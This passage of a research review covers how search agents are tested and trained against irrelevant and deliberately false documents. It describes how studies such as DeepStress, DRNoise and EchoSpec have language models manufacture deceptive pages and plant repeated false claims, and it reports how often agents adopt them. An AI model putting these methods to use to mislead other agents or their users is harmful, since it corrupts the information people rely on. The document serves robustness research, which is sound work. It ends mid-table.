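It's hard to know how much this matters, because Yang and colleagues don't say which ZeroSearch agent they used, only that it was a 7B model. Hugging Face hosts 7B agents trained with a simulated Google, listed on the *ZeroSearch_Policy_Google_V1* page, and a later family trained for Wikipedia. If Yang and colleagues picked one from the Wikipedia family, the change of format was much smaller. Either way, they tested only one of Sun and colleagues' agents, and another might have scored differently.

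The biggest gap in the evidence is the lack of an agent trained with the same simulator but without noise, which also limits the accuracy results. Search-R1, which trained without deliberately added noise, also adopted the false claim more often than the untrained model did, so ordinary training on final answers may explain much of ZeroSearch's weakness. The noise could have made that weakness slightly worse, or it could have reduced it.

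If the agent was one of the 7B models trained on the paper's schedule, three out of four replies it received were noisy by the end of training. Training on that many useless documents didn't make it resistant to false ones.

### ZeroSearch's own goal

Sun and colleagues did not claim that the noise would teach an agent to doubt a source. They wanted to train an agent to search without the cost and unpredictability of a real search engine, and they measured success by the accuracy of its answers.

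*DeepStress* (2026), which tests how search agents behave when given deliberately degraded documents, also lists ZeroSearch with Search-R1 among methods for improving an agent's ability to search.

So the false-claim test is a poor measure of ZeroSearch as a cheap way to teach searching, but it matters to anyone who assumes that practice with "noisy" documents also prepares an agent for deceptive ones. The simulator could probably write deceptive documents too, with a few more words in its prompt asking for a plausible wrong answer and some examples to tune it on.

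## How are false and disreputable documents manufactured, and how do agents react to them?

Researchers usually have a language model write the false and disreputable documents, and occasionally write them by hand. In tests, agents often recover from an irrelevant page by searching again, but they tend to believe a false one. Some small agents trained by reinforcement learning barely react to how a source looks. So far, researchers have mostly used these documents for testing. One drawback of training on them is that they are often exaggerated and written in one model's style.

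### Setting trust, relevance and truth separately

*DeepStress*, by a team from the telecoms company Orange and Aix-Marseille University, replaces the search engine with software that returns one made-up document per query. The team sets the probability that the source looks trustworthy, that the document is relevant, and that its claims are true. The software draws each property separately at random, so a document can be accurate but look disreputable.

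The draws determine the instructions for Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, which writes a paragraph of 80 to 140 words. Its prompt includes the broader question the agent is working on, but tells Gemma to answer only the query. The team prints several results for a search about Debussy's use of orchestral color:

| Type of document | What Gemma receives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Good on all three | Reference passages that come with the question, and a reputable-looking web address | A sober paragraph on Debussy's harmony and impressionism |
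| False | No passages, and an order to make severe factual errors | Debussy is a 17th-century Baroque composer who wrote only for the harpsichord |
| Irrelevant | An unrelated question and its passages | An accurate paragraph on the siege of Sparta in 272 BC |
| Low-credibility | Reference passages, an address from a list of dubious websites, and an order to write clickbait | "OMG you won't believe how Debussy totally changed the game", then mostly accurate facts |

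The dubious addresses come from OpenSources, a public list of websites that Melissa Zimdars and colleagues labeled by type. Yin (2017), who worked with the list in November 2017, noted that its categories range from state-sponsored media to conspiracy sites and that people entered the data by hand. *False, Misleading, Clickbait-y, and/or Satirical “News” Sources*, the guide to the labels, describes them all as open to discussion and revision. The list is now at least nine years old, so some of the sites may have closed or changed hands. Language models may also have seen the names in their training data, so an agent could recognize a notorious address without judging the page.

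The method produces documents quickly. Gemma wrote 809,205 of them in about a week on eight graphics processors, enough for a large training run.

### One false summary beside the true records

*DRNoise* (2026) uses documents written by hand. In each of its 100 tasks, the agent has to combine ordinary business records, because no single true document states the answer. Two separate chains of records lead to the same answer. *DRNoise* then adds one false document that states a different answer outright.

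In one example, the agent must find which supplier had a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. Two chains of documents lead to the correct answer, Brindle Components. The first starts with a directory that lists Brindle as vendor V-73, which the agent can match to other records of certificate expiry dates and shipment arrival times. The second reaches Brindle through payment accounts and gate records. The false document, a short review in a trade publication that looks like any other business article, names Orison Fabrication as the supplier that met both conditions.

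Each agent attempts every question with and without the false document, so the researchers can measure the effect of that one page. Among the four models that did well without it, accuracy fell by 66 to 88 percentage points. DeepSeek V4 Flash dropped from 88.7% to 1.0%, MiMo v2.5 from 82.0% to 1.0%, Gemini 3.5 Flash from 96.3% to 26.0% and GPT-5.4 from 81.7% to 15.7%. A fifth model, Qwen3-32B, dropped only from 13.0% to 5.7%, but it had solved few of the tasks even without the false document.

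GPT-5.4 also made fewer searches with the false page present, 4.5 per task instead of 7.1. It found a complete chain of records in 16 of 100 runs, compared with 45 without the false page. But it could reason about the evidence when it had all of it, answering 91 of the 100 questions correctly when the researchers gave it every record at once along with the false summary.

Agents favor the false page partly because it gives an answer in one sentence, while the records reveal the true answer only after several searches. When the researchers replaced one chain with a report that stated the true answer directly, GPT-5.4's accuracy in the presence of the false page rose from 12% to 63%. Reliable pages on the real web often state the answer, so *DRNoise* is probably harsher than many everyday searches. It is closer to auditing, where records may contradict a confident summary.

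### Varying the publisher and the format

*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes the same false conclusion to different kinds of publishers. For each of 100 research tasks, the model DeepSeek-V4 Pro writes a false conclusion and makes up five institutions at each level of authority (high, medium and low). It then presents the conclusion as an academic paper, a news article, a blog and a social media post from each institution, which makes 60 documents per task. One pilot document, attributed to a finance laboratory, predicts that trusts will become the fastest-growing part of China's financial industry.

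Five language models with search access then check each document. If any of them finds real-world support for the document's central claim, the generator has to revise the document. After manual screening, 5,933 documents remained.

*Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) used GPT-5 to generate miniature internets, with a total of 15,476 articles on 77 websites. Each site has a credibility score, and the articles cite one another. The researchers put one false article at the top of the agent's first search results. The article might cite a made-up study that appears nowhere else in that miniature internet, so an agent can catch it by looking for a second source.

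GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% without the false article to 18.2% with it, although it made about the same number of tool calls (6.45 and 6.61). People who used the same search tool scored 98% without the article and 93% with it. Only a few people took part, all in a single world, but their scores show that a careful reader could detect the falsehoods.

### A training world with retractions

*MetaResearcher* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes the most ambitious design of the group for training on bad documents. It would start with about 32 million real web pages collected for an earlier project, LiteResearcher. Each training episode would take place on a random simulated date, and the search engine would filter and rank its results for that date. For example, an early paper might report a finding, a later correction might retract it, and a new study might confirm it with caveats. The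 agent would have to work out which version is current.

They would also add false articles that imitate prestigious journals and use well-known authors' names, as well as groups of credible-looking experts who contradict each other. Some articles would be accurate except for a few false paragraphs. These would be useful because an agent couldn't simply accept or reject the whole page. In the lighthouse example, a local history page might correctly name the architect and the harbor board but give the wrong year for the lighthouse's first lighting.

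The proposed reward also goes beyond the final answer, giving an agent credit for changing its strategy after a dead end, using varied sources, and finishing in few steps. Rewarding few steps could discourage checking, since confirming an answer takes extra searches. The effect depends on the weight of each part, which Yu and colleagues don't give.

They haven't published any results. They plan to compare agents trained in the full world, in a static world, and in a changing world without planted falsehoods. They predict a 20% improvement in robustness, on a benchmark that is also part of the plan. They warn that obvious fakes would teach an agent nothing, while unfairly deceptive ones could make it too skeptical of legitimate information. To avoid both, they propose several stages of human review.

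### Do the documents match their labels?

*DeepStress* had three colleagues judge 50 randomly chosen documents alongside the reference passages, with at least two people judging each document. Their judgments matched the intended label 96.4% of the time for trustworthiness and 85.5% for factuality.

Most of the disagreement about factuality concerned documents meant to be true. Annotators called these documents false in 13 of 69 judgments, but disagreed with the label in only 1 of 31 judgments on documents meant to be false. Some of the "true" pages therefore probably contain mistakes, even though Gemma had reference passages to work from. The annotators found some of the false claims easy to spot if they knew the topic and plausible if they didn't.

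The sample is small, and it shows only that people can recognize the intended labels, not that the documents resemble real web pages. The 96.4% figure may even count against using the low-credibility pages for training, since it partly reflects how exaggerated they are.

Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if all five of their checking models classified it as misleading. Three of those models also powered the search agents in the main experiment, yet the agents still often adopted the false conclusions. On average, one false document raised the share of reports that endorsed its conclusion from 0% to 54.7%. So a model can identify a false document when its only task is to check it, then rely on the same document when writing a report.

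### How agents react to a disreputable source

*DeepStress* tested 12 systems on 200 questions from HotpotQA and 200 from BrowseComp-Plus, whose harder questions require persistent searching. Each system answered every question in seven settings, for a total of 33,600 runs. Each setting varied at most one of three properties and kept the other two at 100%, so the disreputable pages were meant to be true.

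Search-R1 answered 80.2% of the questions correctly when every source looked trustworthy, 78.2% with an even mix, and 79.0% when every source looked like junk. Three other agents also showed little or no change. In a sample of reasoning steps, Search-R1 almost never commented on the quality of its documents.

Search-R1 lost no accuracy here by ignoring how reputable its sources were, because the junk sites gave correct information. The more cautious systems scored worse. GPT-5-mini, set to high reasoning effort, fell from 63.2% to 33.0% correct as sources became less reputable, mostly because it kept searching until it reached the limit of 100 searches. The GPT-5 models and DR-Tulu, an open model trained to write long answers with citations, also began to name particular websites or sources in their queries more often, apparently to find something better, but every search returned another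 junk page.

Agents' caution toward disreputable sources also helps when those sources give false information. Zhu and colleagues found that agents endorsed false conclusions in 61.0% of reports when the source was a high-authority institution and 46.2% when it was a low-authority one. The gap between formats was wider, with 61.0% for academic papers and 37.5% for social media posts. Authority had an especially strong effect on Google's Gemini Deep Research, which endorsed the conclusion in 54% of reports for high-authority institutions and 8% for low-authority ones.

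*DRNoise* includes a similar comparison, using 81 questions that GPT-5.4 had answered correctly without the false page. The model switched to the false answer on 84.0% of them when the claim came from a trade review, 82.7% when it came from an official audit report, and 54.3% when it came from an anonymous forum post. The forum post also hedged its claim, so the wording may account for part of its lower rate.

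These results suggest that larger models take a source's appearance into account, while Search-R1 and some other small agents mostly ignore it. But the tests used different questions and scoring, so they don't show whether training or model size explains the difference.

### A false page does more harm than an irrelevant one

In *DeepStress*, the 12 systems answered an average of 18% of questions correctly when every document was irrelevant and 17% when every document was false. But they gave confident wrong answers to 49% of questions with false documents and 37% with irrelevant ones. With irrelevant documents, they more often abstained, ran out of searches or failed to finish properly.

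SpiqaDR, the team's own three-billion-parameter agent, abstained on 38.0% of questions when the documents were irrelevant and on 15.2% when they were false. Search-R1 never abstained, and it answered 79.2% of questions incorrectly with irrelevant documents and 89.5% with false ones.

DR-Tulu gave wrong answers to 33.8% of questions with irrelevant documents and 59.1% with false ones. The error rate with irrelevant documents was lower partly because 36.1% of those runs failed to produce a properly marked answer. When the team prevented DR-Tulu from writing out its reasoning, it became the only one of the 12 systems to make more mistakes with irrelevant documents (73.9%) than with false ones (66.9%).

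The mixed settings show how well agents recover. Suppose an agent believed the first page it found and never searched again. Its accuracy with half bad documents would be about halfway between its accuracy with all good documents and with all bad ones. This is a rough guide, since many of the questions need more than one document. The halfway marks are in parentheses, and all figures are percentages of correct answers:

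| System | All documents good | Half irrelevant | Half false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 81.0 | 75.8 (56) | 68.2 (56) |
| GPT-5-nano, medium effort | 82.8 | 79.8 (53) | 66.5 (53) |
| Search-R1 | 80.2 | 67.0 (47) | 51.0 (45) |
| DR-Tulu | 59.8 | 55.8 (36) | 43.9 (35) |
| SpiqaDR | 61.0 | 49.8 (33) | 33.5 (33) |
| AutoRefine | 67.4 | 38.4 (37) | 36.0 (37) |

When half the documents were irrelevant, five of these six systems beat the halfway mark by at least 17 points. The exception was AutoRefine, a small agent that summarizes its evidence after each search and often failed to produce a properly marked answer. When half the documents were false, Search-R1 beat the mark by only about six points, and SpiqaDR barely beat it. Their training may have taught them to replace useless pages but not to question pages that seemed helpful.

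The GPT-5 models did better with mixed evidence, beating the mark by about 13 points. *DeepStress* makes this easier than it might be on the web, because Gemma writes each false document separately. The true documents agree with one another and the false ones usually don't, so an agent that searches several times can look for the consistent answer. This strategy would fail if the false documents all repeated the same claim.

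Some of the correct answers also come from memory. On HotpotQA, GPT-5-mini at medium effort answered 65.5% of questions correctly without a search tool, and still answered 60% correctly when every document was false. On BrowseComp-Plus, whose questions are hard to answer from memory, nearly every system's accuracy fell to almost zero with false documents. A high HotpotQA score may therefore mean that a model already knew the answer and trusted its memory, rather than that it judged the source well.

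The irrelevant documents in *DeepStress* are also unusually easy to dismiss. An agent that searches for Debussy and gets a document about the siege of Sparta can tell that something went wrong. A real search is more likely to return a document about another composer or a different period of Debussy's life. Using documents like these could shrink the measured gap between irrelevant and false documents.

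### What an agent might learn from manufactured pages

*DeepStress* suggests using the same simulator to train agents, but calls its low-credibility signals "almost caricatural". An agent trained on pages like the Debussy one could learn to avoid pages that open with "OMG" without getting any better at judging a professional-looking website with a weak argument. The false claims can be just as crude. An agent needs only a little general knowledge to reject the claim that Debussy was a Baroque composer, but it needs a second source to catch a wrong date in a believable article.

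*DeepStress* sets a document's appearance and truth independently, which is useful in a test because it separates their effects. If they were also independent in training, a disreputable address would not help the agent judge whether a claim was true, and a reward for correct answers would teach it to ignore the address.

*ReliableRAG* (2026), a method for protecting question-answering systems from misinformation, is tested on a mixture of high-credibility sources from Wikipedia and low-credibility sources written by a language model. For each question, the model writes three false documents that all support the same wrong answer. An agent trained on this mixture could succeed by accepting anything that reads like Wikipedia.

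A better mixture would make a page's appearance a useful but unreliable sign of whether it is false. If, as a hypothetical example, 40% of disreputable pages and 10% of respectable ones were false, checking would expose false pages more often among the disreputable ones. But the agent would still lose rewards if it rejected all of them or trusted every respectable page.

The model that writes the false documents can also leave cues that agents learn to use as shortcuts. Zhu and colleagues compared four models before choosing one to write their false documents. GLM-5 added an unrequested author, "Dr. Elena Rostova". Kimi 2.6 began a Chinese-language report in English, and Qwen3.5 gave institutions in a Chinese-language task English names. If one model wrote only the false pages in a training set, an agent could learn to reject pages with such quirks without checking their claims. Yang and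 colleagues reduce this risk by planting true and false claims in the same format.

Even without such obvious slips, generated pages may be too uniform. The *DeepStress* documents for HotpotQA average 103 words, with a standard deviation of only 13, and the prompt always requires a single plain paragraph. *DeepStress* acknowledges that its documents may be cleaner and less varied than real search results. Shah and Ozgur give a similar warning about the prose in their miniature internets. They also left out websites of medium credibility, because models in their pilot tests struggled to tell them from the others. This makes the test clearer, but a training set without such sites would omit some of the hardest judgments.

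Writing documents by hand avoids the patterns of a single generator, but it's slow. *DRNoise* has 100 false pages, while a ZeroSearch training run uses 12,800 questions. An agent trained repeatedly on the same 100 pages could memorize them.

Manufactured falsehoods can also do more damage than ordinary search results. *Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems* (2022) found that adding articles written by the language model GROVER to the evidence available to fact-checking systems lowered their performance by about 40%. Adding real news articles that matched the claims' keywords instead lowered it by about 3%. The real articles were not selected for being false, and few would have directly contradicted a particular claim. An agent trained on manufactured pages would therefore see false answers to its exact question much more often than it probably would on the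 web, and it could become too suspicious.

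## What has training on noisy or conflicting passages achieved?

Models trained on a mix of useful and noisy passages get better at ignoring unhelpful text. There is much less evidence that they learn to reject false text, because researchers have rarely put false passages in these training sets. The task also differs from a search agent's usual one because a retriever or simulated tool supplies good and bad material together. The model has to pick out the useful part but doesn't have to keep searching to get past planted claims.

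### Telling the model what to trust

In *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) described an early method called credibility-aware generation. They labeled each document as having high, medium or low credibility and trained language models to weigh the documents accordingly, so the models did not have to judge credibility themselves.

Pan and colleagues built the training data by using a retriever, a program that ranks texts by how well they match a query, to sort documents and single sentences into the three credibility levels. GPT-3.5 then received the question, the labeled texts and the correct answer, and wrote an explanation of the answer that took the labels into account. The researchers fine-tuned small Llama and Mistral models to write such explanations. Because the training labels measured relevance, a document could not get a low credibility label for being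 false.

The labels in their tests took more into account:

credibility = min(max(R − ⌊T / threshold⌋, 1), S)

R is the document's relevance and S is the reliability of its source, each on three levels. T is the document's age when someone asks the question. A language model chose an age threshold for each question, from one week to six months. A document loses one level for each full threshold period, but never drops below 1, and the lower of the two results becomes its label. This makes sense for news, but for the Kessing Point lighthouse it would give the harbor board's old report the lowest label, even though the report is the primary evidence.

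One test used 480 multiple-choice news questions, with up to three fake articles written by language models for every real one. At the three-to-one ratio, Mistral-7B answered 20.4% of the questions correctly without labels, worse than guessing among four options. It answered 31.5% correctly when the prompt included the labels, and the version trained to use them answered 61.3% correctly. So a model that learns to follow labels based on relevance can also follow labels based on the source.

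Pan and colleagues gave every fake article a low label because they knew it was fake, so the model didn't have to detect anything. Much of the benefit disappears when the labels are less accurate. On MuSiQue, the 7B Llama version scored 34.0% with the retriever's labels and 62.6% with labels that marked exactly which passages supported the answer.

Deleting the documents with low labels worked worse than keeping them. ChatGPT scored 40.8% on the news questions with all the labeled articles and 29.1% without the low-labeled ones. The formula had presumably given some real articles low labels too, since a poor match with the question is enough to lower the label.

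### Training on the worst case

RAAT (retrieval-augmented adaptive adversarial training), which Fang, Bai and colleagues also published in 2024, trains a model on several types of noise and concentrates on the type the model currently handles worst. It gives the model no labels. If a model ignores the lighthouse café's opening hours but relies on the history page that gives 1878, it gets more training on pages like the history page.

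This assumes that the researchers know which types of noise the model will meet and can produce all of them. A worst-first rule can also get stuck on one type. If the passages with that type of noise no longer contain enough evidence to answer the question, the model will always do worst on them, and more practice won't help.

In *ARMOR*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) criticize earlier defenses, including RAAT, for training only one skill at a time, such as filtering documents or deciding when to search.

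### NoisyInstruct and a reward for finding the useful part

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) first measured how much distracting text hurts reasoning models. On MultihopRAG, a set of questions that need several documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 84% to 33% when the input included hard negatives, which are passages that look relevant but don't help. Lee, Jo and colleagues then built a training set called NoisyInstruct, with versions ranging from 4,500 to 4.5 million examples.

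Each example has a question and an answer, and may also have a hint, a distractor, or both. The hint is a short encyclopedia-style text with useful background that doesn't give away the answer. The distractor is a random document, a random chat history or a hard negative.

Gemini 2.5 Pro writes the hard negatives. Under its prompt, each must be a long document that matches the question's topic and style but is "ultimately orthogonal" to it, and must contain nothing that would make a different answer look correct. Gemini then checks that the document leaves the question intact and doesn't reveal the answer. When Lee and colleagues used the same procedure to build their test, these checks removed 2.7% of the examples.

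The checking prompts confusingly describe the distractor as an "incorrect option" that should be factually false. But the prompt that writes the distractors rules out competing answers, so this noise is best classed as irrelevant. For the lighthouse question, a page about how nineteenth-century lighthouse lamps worked would be a suitable hard negative. The history page that gives 1878 would break the rule against competing answers.

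Lee and colleagues trained three models with reinforcement learning and tried two rewards. The outcome reward comes from a judge model that grades the final answer. The rationale-aware reward, or RARE, adds a second score for copying or paraphrasing the helpful information. The model puts this text between two special markers, and the judge checks it against the reference text. A model that reaches the right answer from memory or by luck gets the outcome reward but not the second score.

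These are the average scores on 11 tests with hard negatives:

| Model | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Outcome reward | Outcome reward and RARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 6.3 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 41.6 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers, lowered the scores of both Qwen models. RARE added about two points to the outcome reward at every size.

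The fourfold gain for the Llama model is partly due to Lee and colleagues' use of the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can drag down. The untrained model scored 0.8 on one customer-service test, and training raised that to 7.2. The ordinary average still shows a large gain, from 26.8 to 42.4. Lee and colleagues also report an average of 55.5 for Qwen3-4B with random documents and both rewards, which looks like a mistake because the 11 scores beside it give about 44.6.

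Three of the 11 tests involve retrieved documents, and those matter most for a search agent. With hard negatives, training with both the outcome reward and RARE improved Qwen3-4B by only 3.0 to 3.6 points on each of the three. The trained model scored 32.0 on MultihopRAG and 20.5 on MuSiQue, while a closely related 4B model scored 75.8 and 70.0 without distractors. The Llama model did slightly better on all three tests with the outcome reward alone than with RARE added.

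Qwen3-4B improved much more on the other tests, for example from 14.4 to 25.5 on competition mathematics. One possible reason is that Gemini wrote the hard negatives for both the training set and those tests, whereas those in the retrieval tests came with the original benchmarks. Another is that NoisyInstruct contains a lot of mathematics and science, so the practice itself may have helped. The trained model also improved on tests without distractors. Lee and colleagues didn't train a model on the same questions with the distractors removed, so it's hard to say how much of the gain came from the noise.

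### ARMOR divides the work into three skills

Wang and colleagues think that a model facing noisy search results needs to know when to search, tell useful documents from useless ones, and reason correctly from what is left. ARMOR trains these skills as separate tasks, and a scheduler chooses one task for each round of training.

For the first task, the model breaks a question into smaller ones and decides for each whether to search. If it would answer wrongly without searching, its reward is 1 for searching and −1 for not searching. If it would answer correctly without searching, its reward is 0.5 for not searching and −0.5 for searching. This reduces unnecessary searches, but it also penalizes the model for checking an answer it already has.

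In the second task, the model labels each retrieved document as golden (supports the answer), inconsequential (related but not needed) or irrelevant. The reward depends on how confident the model is in the correct label. In the third task, a language model grades the answers.

None of the three labels means "false". The history page that gives 1878 answers the question directly, so a model trained this way would probably label it golden.

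Wang and colleagues illustrate the skill they want with the question of when Ole Rynning's father was born. The search returns a page about the father, Jens Rynning, born on 30 May 1778, and one about Ole, born in 1809. The ARMOR model labels the son's page inconsequential and answers correctly, while IRCoT, which alternates reasoning and searching without extra training, gives the son's birthday. Both pages are true, so the example requires close reading but not judging whether a source is reliable.

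### How the scheduler picks a task

The scheduler favors the task on which the model's performance is changing most. It gives each task a weight w, which starts at one third, and picks a task with probability

p = (1 − γ) × w / W + γ / 3

where W is the sum of the three weights. The constant γ guarantees every task some practice. It is the square root of 3 × ln(3T) / T, where T is the number of rounds. With 857 rounds, γ is about 0.166, so no task's probability falls below about 5.5%.

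After training on the chosen task, the scheduler calculates the absolute learning progress (ALP):

ALP = |r_new − r_best|

Here r_new is the model's average reward for that task on a separate set of questions, and r_best is its highest earlier reward. ALP counts as 0 for the two tasks that the scheduler didn't choose. Each weight then changes as follows:

w_new = w × exp(γ × ALP / (3p)) + (e / (3T)) × W

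The last term is a small bonus that keeps neglected tasks from fading away.

Suppose all three tasks have a probability of one third, and the scheduler picks document labeling. The model's best reward so far was 0.30, and it now gets 0.50, so ALP is 0.20. Dividing by the probability gives 0.60, and the exponential comes to about 1.034. The task's weight rises from 0.333 to about 0.346, and its probability from 33.3% to about 33.9%. These changes are small, but they add up over hundreds of rounds.

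Dividing by p compensates for the scheduler rarely testing some tasks. If document labeling had a probability of only 10%, the same progress would multiply its weight by about 1.117.

ALP ignores the sign of the change, so a skill that the model is losing also gets more practice. If the reward for document labeling fell from 0.50 to 0.10, ALP would be 0.40, twice as high as in the first example. A task whose reward doesn't change with practice has an ALP near 0 and loses priority, whereas a worst-first rule could keep choosing it.

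In the Qwen3-1.7B run, the scheduler gave most of the early rounds to the decision about when to search, then shifted toward document labeling around round 300. In the Llama-3.2-3B run, the share of rounds given to deciding when to search grew throughout.

### ARMOR on familiar and unfamiliar questions

In a warm-up stage before the scheduled training, Wang and colleagues used worked examples to teach each model to break down questions and label documents. They trained on questions from MuSiQue and a similar dataset, 2WikiMultiHopQA, and held back HotpotQA to test whether the skills carried over.

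This table shows the percentage score for correctness on HotpotQA, as judged by GPT-5:

| Model | After warm-up | ARMOR | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 32.27 | 50.00 | 46.13 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 47.53 | 57.73 | 55.40 |
| Qwen3-4B | 51.07 | 63.13 | 63.93 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 42.53 | 50.07 | 49.53 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.67 | 66.93 | 60.13 |

The scheduled training raised the score by 7.5 to 21 points over the warm-up, so what the model learned works on unfamiliar questions. The method's average lead over its best competitor was only about 2.5 points, compared with about 15 on each of the two sets it had trained on. On Qwen3-4B it scored lower than IRCoT. A gap of two or three points on 500 HotpotQA questions could be chance.

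The comparison with other reinforcement learning methods is less informative because the Search-R1 baseline is weak. Wang and colleagues retrained Search-R1 on the same small models but without the warm-up, because the two methods use different formats. The resulting Qwen3-1.7B agent averaged 26.84 over the three sets, while the untrained model averaged 38.90 when given the retrieved passages.

Wang and colleagues also tested the models with increasing amounts of noise. When four of the five documents were noise, ARMOR still scored 69%, while IRCoT and Search-R1 lost much more accuracy. This is a strong result for irrelevant documents, but it provides little evidence of how the models would handle four documents that agree on a wrong date.

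### Noisy tools

Many agents also use other tools, such as those for looking up orders, processing refunds or booking travel, and these can fail too. Lee and colleagues found that giving models tools raised their scores on clean inputs but lowered them on noisy ones, perhaps because the models relied on whatever the tools returned.

In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained tool-using agents with NoisyAgent, a method that uses Qwen2.5-72B to deliberately add two kinds of noise to the training environment. It can make the simulated customer vague, inconsistent or long-winded. It can also change a tool's output by returning an error, cutting the text short, adding clutter or inserting incorrect information. Of these tool faults, only incorrect information is relevant to credibility.

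The agent tries each task many times, with noise in at most half of the attempts. Chen and colleagues compare noisy attempts only with other noisy attempts, and clean ones only with clean ones. Otherwise, clean attempts would look better just because their tools worked, and training would reinforce behavior that had nothing to do with the success. For example, if half the attempts are noisy, and 60% of clean attempts and 30% of noisy ones succeed, the overall average is 45%, and the clean attempts would be rewarded for beating it.

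Training starts without noise. The scheduler then compares the success rates of clean and noisy attempts at the same tasks. When the gap for one type of noise falls below five percentage points, the scheduler makes that noise harder and more frequent.

Chen and colleagues compared NoisyAgent with the same training algorithm without noise, on six kinds of customer-service task. With noise in the test, NoisyAgent scored an average of 3.8 points higher for Qwen3-8B and 4.7 points higher for Qwen3-32B. Without noise in the test, it scored 1.3 and 1.8 points higher. It led in all 24 comparisons, so the lead is unlikely to be luck. However, an appendix lists the two underlying benchmarks as sources of training tasks, so the tests may have been more familiar to the agents than a new environment would be.

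The gain may have little to do with doubting bad information. In the noisy retail test, the untrained Qwen3-8B made 13.9 tool calls per task and the NoisyAgent version made 11.4. Checking suspicious outputs would probably add some calls, though the trained agent could also have saved others that were pointless. Chen and colleagues looked at 23 tasks that NoisyAgent completed and the untrained model failed. In 78% of them, the untrained model had collected all the information it needed but didn't take the final step. In one, the customer confirmed the return of a keyboard and a mouse, and the model then recommended desk lamps.

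### Irrelevant or false?

The word "noise" covers different material in these projects:

| Training data | Where the noise comes from | Irrelevant or false? |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility-aware generation (Pan and colleagues) | Passages that a retriever ranks low | Irrelevant, although one test adds fake news |
| NoisyInstruct (Lee and colleagues) | Random documents and chats, and on-topic pages by Gemini | Irrelevant |
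| ARMOR (Wang and colleagues) | An ordinary retriever's poor matches | Irrelevant, though often on topic |
| NoisyAgent (Chen and colleagues) | Customers and tools that Qwen2.5-72B disrupts | Mostly errors, gaps and clutter, with some false tool outputs |

Chen and colleagues don't report results separately for the false tool outputs, so we can't tell from their scores whether agents learned to reject them. So none of these four projects shows that a model learned by itself to disbelieve a false passage. EchoSpec targets this problem directly by planting false claims in the corpus.

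Models can gain some resistance to false passages without any training. In *Injecting External Knowledge into the Reasoning Process Enhances Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Tang, Ni and colleagues (2025) placed retrieved passages inside the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, instead of in the prompt. They hoped the model would then check the passages as it checks its own reasoning. With ordinary search results, the average F1 score rose from 32.45 to 40.30 for Qwen3-8B and from 40.56 to 43.41 for Qwen3-32B.

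Tang and colleagues also tested random passages and false ones separately. The false ones came from a dataset that replaces the correct answer in a real passage with a wrong one of the same type, such as another country. The method helped with both, and the improvement was especially clear with the false passages. Training that is said to make models robust should at least beat this method, but neither Lee and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues include it in their comparisons.

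### Does the schedule matter?

Researchers can keep the noise constant, increase it on a schedule, or adjust it to the agent's performance. In ZeroSearch, increasing the noise on a schedule beat keeping it constant by 1.2 to 1.9 points, but the constant runs also contained more noise overall.

Chen and colleagues tested an adaptive schedule more carefully. They trained several versions of Qwen3-8B and measured the percentage of food-delivery tasks that each completed:

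| Training | Test with noise | Test without noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.75 | 13.75 |
| No noise | 16.00 | 21.25 |
| Noise in every attempt | 13.25 | 14.75 |
| Noise in some attempts, constant difficulty | 20.00 | 21.50 |
| Noise in some attempts, adaptive difficulty | 21.50 | 22.25 |

Mixing clean and noisy attempts made the biggest difference. An agent trained with noise in every attempt learned almost nothing and did worse on the noisy test than one that had never seen noise. The adaptive schedule added only 1.5 points on the noisy test, which could easily be chance. The scores fit a test of 100 tasks with four attempts each, so the gain would be six attempts out of 400.

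The ARMOR results look much more favorable to adaptive schedules. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 63.85 over the three question sets with the scheduler, 48.09 with tasks picked at random, and 33.51 with tasks taught one after another in a fixed order. Wang and colleagues attribute the lowest score to the model forgetting earlier skills while it learned later ones.

But the ARMOR scheduler decides which skill to practice, while the amount of noise depends on what the retriever finds. The comparison therefore shows that the order of skills can matter, but not how to schedule bad documents. The random and fixed orders also left the model below the 52.20 it averaged after the warm-up alone, which suggests that the training was unstable.

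The group comparison in GRPO may partly explain this instability. Wang and colleagues used only two attempts per question, and many tasks, such as deciding whether to search, have just a few possible outputs. If both attempts get the same score, the model learns nothing from them. ARMOR therefore compares each attempt with the whole batch of 20. Without this change, the average fell to 54.54, even with the scheduler.

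RAG-RL, a 2025 method by Huang and colleagues, varies the distractors on a planned curriculum. In tests by Wang and colleagues, it averaged 42.56 on Qwen3-1.7B, well below ARMOR. But RAG-RL started without the warm-up, which alone was enough to beat that score, so the gap can't be attributed to ARMOR's adaptive schedule.

Adaptive rules can also increase noise before an agent is ready. Chen and colleagues' rule depends only on the gap between clean and noisy attempts, which can be small because the agent fails at both. Before training, Qwen3-8B completed 1.75% of the travel tasks without noise and 0.75% with it. On tasks like these, the rule would add more noise when the agent had barely learned the task. Requiring a minimum success rate on clean attempts would fix this.

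No one has compared a planned increase in noise with an adaptive one by training the same agent both ways with the same total amount of noise. Until someone does, the best-supported advice is to keep a good share of clean attempts in training.

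## Can an agent be trained to search past repeated false claims?

Training can partly teach an agent to search past repeated false claims. With EchoSpec, Yang and colleagues trained a 7B agent that adopted a false claim about half as often as the untrained model when the corpus contained eight copies of the claim. The agent still answered only one question in six correctly under those conditions. The improvement depended on worked examples of searching past the copies. When the researchers used reinforcement learning alone, the agent became easier to mislead than the untrained model.

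### Where the agents go wrong

Yang and colleagues first checked whether agents misjudge the primary evidence or never see it. They ran the false-claim test and separated the runs that retrieved the evidence from those that didn't. These are the percentages with one copy and with eight, for questions the agent had answered correctly on the clean corpus:

| Agent | Retrieved the evidence | Adopted the false claim after retrieving it | Adopted the false claim without retrieving it |
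|---|---|---|---|
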